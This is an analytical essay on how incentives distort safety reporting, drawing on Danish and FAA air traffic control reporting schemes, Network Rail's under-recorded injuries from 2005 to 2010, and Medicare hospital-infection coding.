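The best-known figures come from Danish air traffic control, which GAIN says received 980 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with 15 the year before. The 15 were all losses of separation, while the 980 included many kinds of event that controllers had not previously reported. Reports of losses of separation rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. If the true number of these losses stayed about the same, controllers had previously reported at most about a third of them.

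The increase in reports was still holding after more than five years. Christensen counted 20,722 reports by March 2007, or about 3,700 a year. The reports also revealed a problem with aircraft and vehicles entering runways when they shouldn't, which analysis traced mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. After a safety campaign, recorded cases in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Private pilots may have become less willing to report these events, but the overall total stayed steady, so there is no sign of a general decline in reporting.

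Denmark's success is good evidence for its reforms as a whole, but it doesn't show how much immunity contributed. The law introduced immunity, secrecy and a duty to report at the same time. The regulator also issued new lists of reportable events, and air traffic control held briefings for its staff. The fall in reports after 1997 suggests that secrecy itself was important.

### The FAA's programme for controllers

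The FAA began its Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP) in July 2008 and had extended it to every air traffic facility by October 2010. The FAA copied the design from similar programmes at airlines. Unlike NASA's system, ATSAP gives the employer and the union a say in what happens to each report.

The FAA's *Air Traffic Safety Action Program* (2009) sets out the rules for controllers' reports. A controller who makes an error files a report online within 24 hours of the end of the working day. Analysts remove the names and combine reports of the same event. A committee then decides whether to accept the report. Its three members represent FAA air traffic management, the controllers' union and the FAA office that oversees air traffic safety. They decide by consensus, so each member must find the outcome acceptable, though not necessarily ideal.

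Once the committee accepts a report, managers cannot discipline or decertify the controller over the event. The committee can recommend training, and a controller who fails to complete it loses the protection. The programme excludes deliberate violations, gross negligence, crime, substance abuse and intentional falsification.

The 24-hour deadline does not apply to "sole-source" reports. The term normally means that the FAA has no other evidence of the event, but the agreement with the union also uses it for any report by a controller who has committed an operational error or deviation. *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the FAA's parent department, the DOT, found that committees sometimes ignored the deadline for other reports too, because management had told them to do so to win the staff's trust. A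 controller could then wait until discovery seemed likely and still receive protection. When waiting carries no penalty, controllers have little incentive to report an error that nobody else has noticed.

ATSAP had collected more than 41,000 reports by the end of 2011, including reports of specific events and general safety concerns. More than 60% of the 21,462 eligible employees had filed at least one, according to *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety*, a statement by the controllers' union, NATCA.

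The reports also led to fixes. In its reply to the auditors, the FAA said that the committees had issued 79 requests for corrective action and that 29 were complete. One concerned the phrase "full length", which could mislead pilots when construction had shortened a runway. Information that ATSAP shared with airlines also exposed faulty wind equipment at Chicago's Midway airport, and the FAA replaced it.

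### Did protection cause the jump in recorded errors?

The official count of operational errors stayed between 1,234 and 1,391 a year from fiscal 2006 to fiscal 2009, then rose from 1,234 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010. The FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting through ATSAP and new software that detected losses of separation near airports. If this was right, most of the additional errors were ones that would previously have gone unrecorded.

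*FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2013) reports that recorded errors at en route centres rose by 39%, from 353 to 489. These centres had used automatic detection for years, so a new promise of protection for people who report errors probably explains little of the increase.

The auditors also found that 147 of the new errors came from a change in classification. Southern California's approach control facility had a waiver that let aircraft landing at the same time fly closer together than the usual rules allowed. In 2010 the FAA's safety oversight office withdrew the waiver as unsafe and reclassified landings under it as operational errors.

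Subtracting the centres and the reclassified landings from the national totals leaves the errors that protection might explain:

| | Fiscal 2009 | Fiscal 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1,234 | 1,887 | +53% |
| En route centres | 353 | 489 | +39% |
| All other facilities | 881 | 1,398 | +59% |
| Other facilities, without the 147 landings | 881 | 1,251 | +42% |

The remaining increase of 42% is close to the 39% increase at the centres. If errors at the other facilities had risen as fast as at the centres, they would have reached about 1,220. Better reporting could then explain only 31 errors, or 5% of the national increase of 653. If the true number of errors rose equally fast everywhere, the reporting rate at towers and approach facilities rose by only about 2.5%, for example from 60% to 61.5%.

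This calculation makes strong assumptions. It treats the 147 landings as an addition to the 2010 count, with no equivalent in 2009, and it assumes that true errors rose at the same rate in two quite different kinds of work. If true errors rose by only 20% near airports, the reporting rate there must have risen by about 18%, from 60% to 71% in the same example. The average also combines very different increases. Errors at approach facilities alone rose by 86%, including the reclassified landings, so errors at towers must have risen much less. The close match between 42% and 39% may be partly a coincidence.

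Automatic detection still relies on human judgement, because staff must decide after each alert whether a controller made an error. The auditors note that better replay tools had made errors easier to confirm, and that the FAA had become stricter about controllers who didn't correct a pilot for repeating an instruction incorrectly. If these changes also affected the centres, part of their 39% increase came from better investigation rather than more errors. That would weaken the evidence that flying had become more dangerous, but it wouldn't mean that ATSAP caused the increase.

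The evidence from more serious errors is mixed. Category A errors, the most severe, rose 16%, from 37 to 43, a change small enough to be chance. The combined rate of category A and B errors rose 36%, from 2.44 to 3.32 per million flights handled. Serious errors are harder to overlook than minor ones, so this increase supports the view that at least some of the rise was real. But category B includes many moderate errors, which can also go unreported, as they did at Dallas.

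Many ATSAP reports never reached the official count, which is another reason to doubt that ATSAP caused the jump. If only the controller knew about an error, an ATSAP report fulfilled the duty to report it. The controller did not have to tell the facility's managers, and the committee did not tell them either. The audit of ATSAP found that managers' official database lacked about half of the events that controllers had reported. *The State of Aviation Safety and FAA's Oversight* (Guzzetti, 2012) gives the missing share for fiscal 2011 as 62%, or 5,279 of 8,473 reports. Guzzetti, an assistant inspector general, told Congress that his office had found no evidence that ATSAP was the main cause of the increase.

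ATSAP may therefore have greatly improved the FAA's knowledge of errors without much changing the official count. It could even have lowered that count if some controllers filed a confidential report instead of an official one. The 5,279 reports cannot be added to the 1,895 official errors of fiscal 2011, because they include potential losses of separation and other safety events, and several people may report the same event. But if even a tenth of them described separate, uncounted errors, the official count was too low by more than 500.

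The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA add losses of separation from ATSAP to its official count. The FAA cited legal and technical problems and said its detection software caught the vast majority anyway. The auditors replied that they knew of no attempt to compare the two sources. Staff then investigated a software alert only if the aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. The FAA had moved investigations from local facilities to three regional offices in January 2012, partly because of the Dallas cover-ups, but those offices had only 16 investigators. The FAA expected full use of the software to send the offices another 600 to 900 reports a day.

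Another reclassification made the next year's figures look stable. Official errors rose from 1,887 to 1,895 in fiscal 2011. That total left out 157 take-offs and landings at Charlotte, North Carolina, which controllers had allowed while part of a disabled airliner was inside the runway's protected area. Senior FAA officials decided that safety had not been compromised and classified them as non-events. Had the 157 operations been counted, errors would have risen by about 9%. The decision may have been reasonable, but this one judgement about a disabled aircraft changed the apparent national trend.

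### Is it an amnesty?

Critics of ATSAP objected that it protected people who did not deserve it. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the committees had accepted reports about controllers who had fallen asleep, watched a personal video player on duty, or refused to take over aircraft from colleagues promptly. The FAA therefore could not discipline these controllers. By December 2011 the committees had rejected only 8 of more than 28,000 event reports under the rule that excludes gross negligence and deliberate violations.

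The auditors acknowledged that such cases were a very small share of the total, and they said it was wrong to see ATSAP as an amnesty. They objected to the lack of accountability. Committees could refer misconduct to a separate programme in which controllers dealt with their colleagues' behaviour, but it kept no records of its decisions, and the committees learned only that the matter was "resolved".

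*Embracing Skill Enhancement* (Rosenkrans, 2012) recounts that the head of the managers' association told Congress that managers could no longer correct poor performance as they saw fit, and that controllers might use reports to avoid punishment. The auditors describe a controller who caused a serious loss of separation between a small aircraft and a Boeing 737 eight days after qualifying for the position. The manager asked for extra training, but the committee refused because the controller had no "performance history". Committees assigned training in only 108 of about 8,500 cases in fiscal 2011.

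In its reply, the union defended the programme as a whole but did not address the sleeping or video cases. It argued that no other safety programme had found and fixed as many problems, and that controllers learned more from effective training than from punitive training. It also rejected the auditors' demand that committees verify every report, saying that unfiltered accounts were valuable because investigators could compare them with what had actually happened. That argument works for events with recordings or other evidence, but it is weaker for the unknown events, because the committees did not gather further information on them for fear of exposing the reporter.

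The FAA said that the sleeping case involved mitigating circumstances and that it had ultimately corrected several systemic problems. If the controller was exhausted because of how the job was organised, this is how a just culture should work. The video player is harder to excuse, because watching one is deliberate and ATSAP's own rules exclude violations that are not inadvertent. The objection is therefore strong against how committees applied the rules, but much weaker against protected reporting itself. In 2012 the FAA and the union added a test of whether the controller "knowingly introduced an unacceptable level of risk", though the auditors doubted that committees would find it easier to apply than "gross negligence".

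There is a more fundamental disagreement about accidents. NASA's system and the Danish law exclude them, but ATSAP accepted them. The auditors saw no reason to offer immunity for information that accident investigators would collect anyway. The FAA replied that controllers might be more candid in an ATSAP report than in an interview, and it refused to change the rule.

### The Washington collision and the programmes in 2026

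Protected reporting is now a routine part of American aviation. NASA's reporting system turned 50 in April 2026. It has received more than 2.3 million reports and usually receives more than 10,000 a month. Controllers sent only 266 of the 8,846 reports it received in February 2026, while airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695. The FAA's 2021 rules still direct controllers to ATSAP for protection from penalties. According to SKYbrary, Denmark still requires reports, keeps them confidential and gives reporters immunity.

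People who run these programmes have learned to distrust a falling number of reports. In 2025 ACSF, a safety organisation for charter airlines, found that its members' employees were reporting fewer regulatory violations. It suggested that safety or training might have improved, but warned that employees might instead be taking part less (AIN, 2025). AIN noted that the second explanation could be more likely because reports to NASA remained high, at about 11,000 a month.

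Collecting many reports does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. On 29 January 2025 a regional airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. In March 2025 the NTSB reported that airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

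The NTSB also reviewed voluntary safety reports and FAA data going back to 2011. It found that at least once a month, an airliner's crew had received an instruction from a collision-avoidance system to take evasive action because of a helicopter. The helicopter route stayed open throughout those years, though the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the FAA could have used the data at any time to recognise the problem and re-examine the route.

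## Injury reports at Britain's Network Rail, 2005 to 2010

Managers at Dallas knowingly kept errors out of the count, but at Network Rail, which owns and maintains most of Britain's railway, hundreds of injuries seem to have gone unreported without any director asking for it. To make the work safer, the company set injury targets, ranked its maintenance units in a league table and gave out fleeces for injury-free years. Between 2005 and 2010, the number of less serious injuries it recorded fell by two thirds, while the number of serious injuries hardly changed. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), a study by the rail industry's safety body, estimated that 500 to 600 injuries were missing, largely because staff and contractors feared the consequences of reporting them.

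### What the company counted

British regulations known as RIDDOR required employers to report certain injuries at work. Railway companies sent these reports to the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR). A major injury was any on a fixed list that included amputations, most broken bones, some dislocations and any injury that kept the worker in hospital for more than 24 hours. A lost-time injury was a less serious one that kept someone from doing their full usual work for more than three days in a row, not counting the day of the accident.

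An injury could count as "lost-time" even if the worker took no time off. Suppose a track worker sprained an ankle on a Friday, had the weekend off, and answered phones on Monday and Tuesday because the ankle was still too weak for track work. Counting the weekend, that was four days, so the employer had to report the injury. A sprain like this was easier to overlook than a broken leg because someone had to ask about it.

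Managers watched the accident frequency rate, which was the number of deaths, major injuries and lost-time injuries over the past 12 months per 100,000 hours worked. It was not weighted by severity, so a sprained ankle counted as much as a death. Lost-time injuries made up about three quarters of the total in 2005–06, so the rate could fall a long way if they went unrecorded.

In 2008 Network Rail added a second measure that weighted injuries by severity, counting 10 major injuries or 200 lost-time injuries as equal to one death. This gave people much less reason to hide a sprain, but the measure was a poor way to detect hidden sprains. RSSB calculated that including the missing lost-time injuries would have raised it by only about 5.5% in 2009–10.

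### A fall in only one kind of injury

The table compares the lost-time injuries that Network Rail originally reported to its managers with the major injuries it found when it later corrected its files. Both counts include contractors' staff.

| Year to March | Lost-time injuries, as first reported | Major injuries, corrected | Lost-time injuries per major injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 301 | 101 | 3.0 |
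| 2007 | 216 | 91 | 2.4 |
| 2008 | 184 | 105 | 1.8 |
| 2009 | 161 | 130 | 1.2 |
| 2010 | 102 | 96 | 1.1 |

Lost-time injuries fell by 66% and major injuries by 5%. The last column is the severity ratio, the number of minor incidents recorded for each serious one. Less work would lower both counts but leave the ratio about the same, so it cannot explain the fall in the ratio. ORR mentioned the falling ratio in papers it sent to Network Rail for 2007–08 and 2008–09, but did not ask the company to investigate until April 2010.

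In the 1930s, H. W. Heinrich proposed that minor and serious injuries occur in a fairly steady proportion, with 29 minor injuries for every major one. A 1969 study of 1.75 million accidents found about 10 minor injuries per major one, and a 1975 study found 3 that involved up to three days' absence. The ratio varies with the definitions and the kind of work, and RSSB acknowledged that the validity of these models is disputed. A fall of almost two thirds in one company's ratio within four years, under the same legal definitions, is therefore much stronger evidence than a ratio borrowed from another industry, which is weak evidence on its own.

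Injuries just serious enough to count against someone became scarce, while minor injuries too slight to be reportable rose from about 14 to 18 for every major injury. Network Rail had issued better gloves and banned Stanley knives for stripping cables, which should prevent cuts but not broken legs. If these safety measures were the reason for the change, though, the slightest injuries should have become rarer too.

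### Estimating the missing reports

Nobody had an independent count of these injuries, like the radar recordings at Dallas. RSSB used the severity ratio instead:

missing lost-time injuries = expected ratio × major injuries − recorded lost-time injuries

For example, if the true ratio of lost-time to major injuries is 3:1, a division with 50 major injuries should have recorded 150 lost-time injuries. If it recorded only 60, then 90 are missing and the reporting rate is 60/150, or 40%. The method assumes that nearly all major injuries are recorded. If some are missing too, it underestimates the number of missing lost-time injuries.

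RSSB applied a ratio of 3:1 to two parts of the company. The projects division, where most of the injured worked for contractors, appeared to have left out about 480 lost-time injuries over five years. The maintenance division, which mostly used Network Rail's own staff, had a normal ratio until 2008 and then left out about 112 in two years. Together, the two divisions recorded 854 injuries and left out about 590, a reporting rate of 59%. Using expected ratios from 2.7:1 to 3:1, RSSB estimated that 500 to 600 injuries were missing, or 37% to 42% of the true total. For the whole company, including divisions with few injuries, it estimated that 27% to 34% were missing.

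The exact number of missing injuries is uncertain because the 3:1 ratio is uncertain, but any plausible ratio leaves hundreds missing. Before Network Rail took over maintenance from outside companies in 2004, the ratio had ranged from 2.6:1 to 4.5:1 over three years. Mining and utilities had about 3.4:1, and London Underground's track and signal staff had at least 5:1. Construction had only about 2:1, and much of the projects division's work resembles construction. If 2:1 was right for that division and 3:1 for maintenance, the number missing drops to roughly 360, or 30%. But 2:1 is probably too low, because the Health and Safety Executive, which supplied the construction figures, believed that most industries under-reported their less serious injuries.

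The best test came in the summer of 2010, when Network Rail briefed staff and contractors again on what they had to report and began to check accident reports more closely. Over the next six four-week periods, the ratio rose to 2.9:1 in maintenance and 2.5:1 in projects, or 2.7:1 for the two together. The gloves were still effective, so the rise is strong evidence that better equipment did not explain the earlier fall.

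In those six periods of 2009, staff recorded 835 minor injuries and classed 32 of them as reportable. In the same periods of 2010, they recorded 801 and classed 82 as reportable. The total hardly changed, which suggests that many of the missing reportable injuries had been recorded but classed as non-reportable, and that fewer had been left out of the database altogether. Reportable injuries rose from 4 to 29 in London North West, but only from 10 to 14 in London North Eastern.

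Network Rail's own search of five years of files found a net 76 additional lost-time injuries, about an eighth to a seventh of RSSB's estimate. The company said that the records held too little information to identify more, and that it was too late to question the people involved. That is believable, since a file that lists only "sprained ankle" doesn't show whether the worker was fit on the fourth day, and an injury that nobody recorded has no file. The search confirms that injuries were misclassified, but not how many. Its results fit the suspected timing, because all of the net increase came from the last three of the five years, and 80 of the corrections came from the last two.

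Contractors' own records suggest the problem was wider. A 2009 study collected 3,316 incidents of all types from eight companies' databases and found only 33% of them in the national rail safety database. Most of the missing incidents were within the national database's scope.

### What a report cost maintenance staff

In 2006 Network Rail began giving certificates to teams that went 100, 200 or 300 days without a reportable injury. Teams that reached 365 days also received fleeces and mugs. Many people liked the awards and wore the fleeces with pride. But the company also posted each section manager's number of injury-free days on notice boards and sent the lists to train operators. Managers with low numbers saw this as "naming and shaming".

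The maintenance division added a league table of its 40 local units in October 2007, after such tables had worked well in the gas industry. Taken alone, the scoring used in 2008–09 was quite sensible. A unit lost 50 points for a lost-time injury, but gained 40 for a good accident report and 20 each for a reconstruction and a review meeting, so a unit that investigated an injury thoroughly could come out 30 points ahead.

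Losing a certificate reduced a unit's score far more than the official 50-point penalty for an injury. In 2009–10 a unit received 10 points per member of staff for 365 days without a reportable injury. An average unit of 430 people therefore lost 4,300 points, or 86 times the official penalty, if an injury kept it from getting the certificate. It could lose about 5,100 more if it would otherwise have reached 500 days. The table also divided the 50-point penalty by the size of the unit but added the certificate points in full, which made the difference even larger.

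How much a team lost by reporting an injury therefore depended on the date. In the inequality d < C / (C + K), C was small for an injury in the first week of a new run and very large for the same injury on day 360, although the chance of discovery was the same. In September 2009 the company extended the rule to all injuries that led to any lost working time, which made certificates harder to win but gave teams a reason to hide less serious injuries as well.

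Injuries affected the ranking less than many people thought. When Network Rail recalculated the 2009–10 table without injuries, the first and last units kept their places and the biggest change was nine places. About 40% of the average unit's score came from managers' safety tours. Frontline staff told RSSB that they assumed injuries mattered most, but that the table would not stop them from reporting one.

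Their managers felt the pressure more. The ten lowest-scoring units had to explain themselves to the maintenance director every four weeks, and the score counted towards unit managers' annual assessments. After a reportable injury, the section manager had to travel to headquarters in London. The director apparently used these visits to discuss safety with the group, but section managers expected a reprimand, and for some the journey alone was enough to deter them from reporting. Staff noticed that senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?"

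Some section managers passed the pressure on to their staff. Callers to RSSB's confidential line described managers who gave people less overtime or worse shifts after they reported accidents. Repeated reorganisations made this more frightening, because staff thought a reputation for trouble could make them lose their jobs in the next round of redundancies.

The absence policy had a similar effect. Three absences within six months could put an employee on the first stage of a formal process, three more could bring a final warning, and another three could mean dismissal. Managers could leave work injuries out of the count and said they normally did, but staff generally believed that injuries counted like any other absence. Though mostly mistaken, this belief could keep injuries out of the record. An injured worker could avoid the risk of discipline by struggling on with help from workmates,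 or by not reporting the injury if the next few days were already rest days.

### What a report cost contractors

Contractors had more to lose because Network Rail dominated the market for railway work. It set injury targets for every main contractor that worked more than a million hours a year. Its national target for 2010–11 was 0.15 reportable injuries per 100,000 hours, or 1.5 a year for a contractor working a million hours. Such a contractor would meet the target with one injury and miss it with two. Numbers this small are a very poor measure of a company's safety, but contractors believed that their bids depended on them.

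In 2006 Network Rail suspended Carillion, a large construction company, from bidding for new work because of its safety performance. Contractors were convinced that Carillion's accident rate was the reason, and some thought Network Rail had in effect punished it for reporting honestly. A single injury could also cost a track renewal contractor up to £100,000 in a good year through its effect on a shared bonus. At a meeting of contractors, one person said it was normal for a Network Rail route director to ring a contractor's managing director on Monday morning and yell about a weekend injury.

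Some companies had an unwritten policy of not reporting lost-time injuries. Others avoided checking whether injured people had recovered, and some injured workers were paid to return on light duties so that their cases would look less serious. RSSB also heard that companies credited extra working hours to a project, which lowered the injury rate without changing the number of injuries.

Individual workers also had reasons not to report injuries. People on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work, may have done up to 80% of the work by contract staff. They got no sick pay and feared that nobody would hire them again if they reported an injury. If someone reported an accident, the company might test everyone nearby for drugs and alcohol and send them home unpaid for up to ten days while it waited for the results.

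Even a helpful report could cause trouble for the person who made it. The driver of a track machine once mentioned that he had come across a gang of workers where he had not expected one. Everyone was in a safe position, but he thought there was a small lesson to learn. Network Rail declared a near miss and opened a full investigation, and he had to take time off work and travel to give evidence. He reportedly said that he would have kept quiet if he had known this would happen.

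### Fear or confusion?

RSSB concluded that most of the missing reports had been deliberately withheld by people who knew the rules. It based this largely on 81 interviews and 36 contacts through the confidential line, 31 of them from people who believed that injuries were going unreported. People with a grievance are more likely to call such a line, and RSSB said that its sample was not statistically representative. But some line managers had deliberately kept the invitation to call from their staff, which suggests a lack of openness.

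Honest mistakes played a part. Until December 2010 the accident form asked only whether the worker had lost time and how many days, and the database classed the injury as reportable if the worker had lost more than three. If someone came back after two days but could not lift anything for a week, the database wrongly left the injury out. Network Rail was encouraging more injured people to return early on light duties in these years, so this flaw alone would have lowered the count. Some managers also mistakenly left out injuries that had aggravated an old back or knee problem.

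The recovery in 2010 does not settle the question, because the new briefing both explained the rules and told everyone that headquarters now wanted the reports. The company had also removed the points for injuries and certificates from the league table for 2010–11.

The timing in the two divisions is more informative:

| Year to March | Maintenance: lost-time injuries per major injury | Projects: lost-time injuries per major injury |
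|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2007 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2008 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2009 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2010 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

In projects, the ratio was already low in 2005–06, soon after Network Rail began to judge contractors by their accident rates, and it halved in the year after Carillion's suspension. In maintenance, it stayed near 3:1 until the league table was introduced, then fell by about half in two years. The table applied only to maintenance. Confusion about light duties would not obviously produce this pattern, although the yearly numbers are small and other things changed at the same time. The incentives are therefore more likely to be the main cause, but the evidence does not show how much of the fall each one explains.

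### What the directors knew

RSSB found no evidence that any director or senior manager told staff to hide injuries or misread the rules. Directors believed that their safety measures had brought the rate down. Their safety training did not cover severity ratios, and nobody audited the figures. Members of the panel overseeing the review said senior managers were more willing to accept good news than bad. A retired employee called it "unbelievable" that so many safety professionals had looked at the charts without seeing the problem.

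The public argument had started over bonuses. The Unite union had attacked Network Rail for paying seven directors bonuses that depended partly on its safety record, according to *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011), a report in the trade magazine SHP. RSSB found that no formula linked directors' bonuses to injury counts. The pay committee could adjust the total for safety, and for 2009–10 it cut the award by a fifth, mainly because three workers had died. The committee also praised the company's progress, including a 30% drop in the accident rate, but part of that drop was fictitious.

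RSSB judged that correct figures would have made little or no difference to the bonus award and that bonuses were not a significant cause of the under-reporting. This is convincing as far as the directors are concerned, but less so at lower levels, because some managers had accident rates in their personal objectives and one contractor's employee said a single reportable injury cut the company's bonus by 10% to 15%.

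Network Rail (2011) accepted the findings and took "some comfort" that there was no link to executive bonuses. Bob Crow, leader of the RMT rail union, blamed business targets that had "overridden safety reporting". RSSB held that targets can work in a company that treats a missed target as a chance to learn, but that targets combined with Network Rail's culture had caused the problem. It still recommended that the company keep measuring injury rates but stop using them as targets.

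### After 2010

Network Rail followed much of this advice. Arup's *Data assurance 2011-2012, Q3 Safety Risk* (2012), an audit for the company and the regulator, found that by early 2012 Network Rail had abolished injury targets at all but the highest level, where the government required one, and had ended every link between accident rates and bonuses. Staff now compared their records with ORR's and regularly reviewed the severity ratio.

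In maintenance the ratio had reached 4.5:1, which suggests that RSSB's 3:1 was, if anything, too low for that division. In projects it was only 1.6:1, below the 2:1 that Arup considered normal for construction. Self-employed workers may explain the difference. The auditors visited two firms that supplied them and saw no direct evidence of hidden injuries, but thought most minor accidents would be "shrugged off" by people afraid of losing work. Neither firm had heard of Network Rail's campaign to encourage near-miss reports.

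Arup raised its grade for the injury figures from B3 to B2, which means accurate to within 5% rather than 10% on the scale as set out in ORR's *Review of Occupational Health Data* (2022). But the auditors checked the accuracy of the injury rates by comparing the published graphs with the company's database, so they could not detect injuries that were never entered in it.

A year later, Arup's *Review of Safety Data, 2012-13* (2013) compared six contractors' records with the reports on ORR's website. Four matched. Carillion had recorded 13 reportable accidents and Babcock 9, but ORR had only 3 from each. Both companies may have reported the missing accidents, because their records showed them as reported to the authorities. Some belonged with the Health and Safety Executive, which normally handles accidents away from the railway itself. The companies could not prove that they had reported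 the others because ORR's website issued no receipts. By then the league table was gone, but Network Rail and its contractors still did not routinely compare their records.

More recent figures cannot show whether the reporting rate has stayed up, because the law now requires a report after more than seven days' incapacity instead of three, and the published totals cover train companies as well as Network Rail. ORR's *Rail safety April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) counts 123 injuries to mainline railway workers in the most serious reportable category, up from 99 the year before. Injuries causing more than seven days' incapacity had risen for four years in a row. The two categories moved in the same direction, unlike in 2005 to 2010, but rail traffic was also recovering from the pandemic.

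Network Rail now invites the general secretary of the RMT to its board's safety committee meetings to provide "independent challenge", according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2026* (2026). Hines, the regulator's chief inspector, still has doubts about what boards are told. In *Chief Inspector's review*, which covers the year to March 2026, he called Network Rail's safety performance stable but named track workers' safety as a key concern. He also complained that checks across the industry too often find that safety arrangements "exist on paper", with little evidence that they work in practice.

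## Medicare penalties and ratings: hospital infections and nursing-home falls

Network Rail had no independent count of its injuries, so RSSB had to estimate the number missing. American healthcare allows a better check, because the same infection or broken hip often appears in two sets of records, kept by different people for different purposes. In 2008 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, stopped paying hospitals extra for certain infections caught in hospital. Over the next three years, hospitals marked nine in ten of the urinary catheter infections on their bills as present when the patient arrived, while infection rates recorded outside the billing system did not change. Nursing-home staff left 43% of serious falls out of the records used for the homes' public ratings, according to a comparison with hospital bills. Money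 and ratings probably explain some of this misreporting, but much of the missing data in healthcare has other causes.

### How one code decides the payment

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed price for each stay, based on the patient's diagnosis-related group, a category that combines the main diagnosis with any secondary ones that make treatment more expensive. Suppose a patient comes in for a hip replacement and gets an infection from a urinary catheter during the stay. If a plain hip replacement pays $12,000 and one with a complication pays $15,000 (invented prices), the infection brings the hospital another $3,000. In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati cite research which found that a hospital's margin on an intensive-care patient could rise more than eightfold if the patient caught an infection there.

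Congress tried to end this in 2005. It told the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, to choose conditions that were costly or common, that moved a case into a better-paid group, and that hospitals could reasonably have prevented. CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Conditions* lists 14 categories, including severe pressure ulcers (bedsores), injuries from falls, objects left inside patients after surgery, and infections from catheters in the bladder or in a blood vessel. Since October 2007, hospitals have had to state on each bill whether a diagnosis was present on admission. Since October 2008, if a listed condition was not present on admission, Medicare has paid as though the patient never had it.

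In the example, the hospital gets $15,000 if it marks the infection as present on admission and $12,000 if it doesn't. The hospital makes that entry itself, and the right answer isn't always obvious. Hospitals typically count an infection as present on admission if they detect it within 48 hours, so a hospital that tests late can wrongly record an infection the patient arrived with as one acquired there. A specialist who translates doctors' and nurses' notes into billing terms usually enters the code.

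A hospital can therefore avoid the rule by reclassifying an infection the patient caught there as present on admission, much as managers at Dallas filed controllers' errors as pilot deviations. It can also fail to report the infection by leaving it off the bill.

### The codes changed but the infections did not

Calderwood, Kawai and colleagues (2018), in *Centers for medicare and medicaid services hospital-acquired conditions policy*, examined bills for 65 million Medicare stays at 3,291 hospitals between 2007 and 2011. Infection Control Today's *CMS Policy to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Conditions Had Minimal Impact* (2018) is the source of the percentages and totals below for urinary infections from catheters, and the other numbers are calculated from them.

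| | 2007 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a catheter infection code | 6,172 | 6,448 |
| Share marked not present on admission | 99.8% | 10.7% |
| Number marked not present on admission | about 6,160 | about 690 |
| Number marked present on admission | about 12 | about 5,760 |

Taken at face value, these bills would mean that hospitals had prevented 89% of their catheter infections in four years. Bloodstream infections from central lines (catheters in large veins) show a similar pattern. After the rule took effect, hospitals marked 82% of them as present on admission, compared with about 1% in 2007.

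Another count of the same kinds of infection shows no such success. Infection prevention teams at many hospitals look for infections using standard definitions and report them to a national surveillance network run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Hospitals still control this count, so it isn't fully independent, but the 2008 rule did not tie payment to it. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) used data from 398 hospitals or hospital systems from January 2006 to March 2011. It compared the two catheter infections with pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the rule did not cover.

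All three infections had been declining long before October 2008, and the rule made no significant difference to any of them. After adjusting for the earlier trend, the rate after the rule was 1.00 times the rate before it for bloodstream infections, 1.03 times for urinary infections, and 0.99 times for the pneumonia used as a comparison. Lee and colleagues found the same in states that did not require hospitals to report infections, and in hospitals of every size and ownership type. The results do not exclude a very small benefit, but they do rule out the apparent fall of almost 90% in the billing data.

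### How many of the codes were wrong?

The innocent explanation is that the code was new. Hospitals did not have to say whether an infection was present on admission until October 2007, so for most of that year "not present" cannot have been a considered judgement. Even then, they seem to have hardly used the new code. They probably billed for about 1,500 catheter infections in the last three months of the year, but they marked only about a dozen as present on admission in the whole year. The 99.8% is therefore a very poor baseline, and the fall to 10.7% does not measure how many codes were false.

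Hospitals also had a new reason to test patients on arrival and record the results. Many patients, such as nursing-home residents who have had a catheter for months, already have infections when they arrive. Calderwood said that it was worth investigating whether hospitals were using the codes incorrectly or making "a greater effort to document conditions" at admission. The total number of coded infections rose by only 4%, so hospitals may have relabelled their own infections, or most of the infections they coded in 2007 may have been present at admission.

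Checking medical records is a better test, but the two reviews that did so had different results. Meddings and others checked 80 records at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2010 and found both kinds of error. At least a third of the catheter infections marked as present on admission had begun in hospital, according to Calderwood's summary of the study. A federal review of a few hundred records from across the country found very little miscoding. Bastani and colleagues attribute the difference to small samples, since these infections are rare and checking records by hand is expensive.

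Bastani and colleagues looked for miscoding indirectly, by comparing states with strict and lax reporting rules. Some states required hospitals to report infections in detail and analyse the causes, while others required much less. Hospitals in the strict states should have fewer infections of their own, because they have to work on prevention, and should be better at spotting infections on arrival. If everyone coded accurately, hospitals in the lax states would therefore report relatively more hospital-acquired infections and relatively fewer that were present on admission. The Medicare bills did not fit this pattern. The researchers estimated that over 10,000 of the nearly 60,000 catheter infections that hospitals billed each year as present on admission, or 18.5%, had really begun in hospital.

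The estimate depends on patients in the two groups of states being equally prone to infection once the researchers had allowed for age, medical history and similar factors. It also measures miscoding only relative to the strict states, so it would miss any that was common everywhere. It seems the best available figure, and it implies that most of the codes were right.

Even so, a moderate error rate can hide most hospital-acquired infections. If 18.5% of the 5,760 urinary infections marked as present on admission in 2011 were actually acquired in hospital, about 1,070 were mislabelled. Hospitals would then have correctly coded only 690 of the roughly 1,760 hospital-acquired infections on the bills, or 39%. With the Michigan figure of one third, the rate would be 26%.

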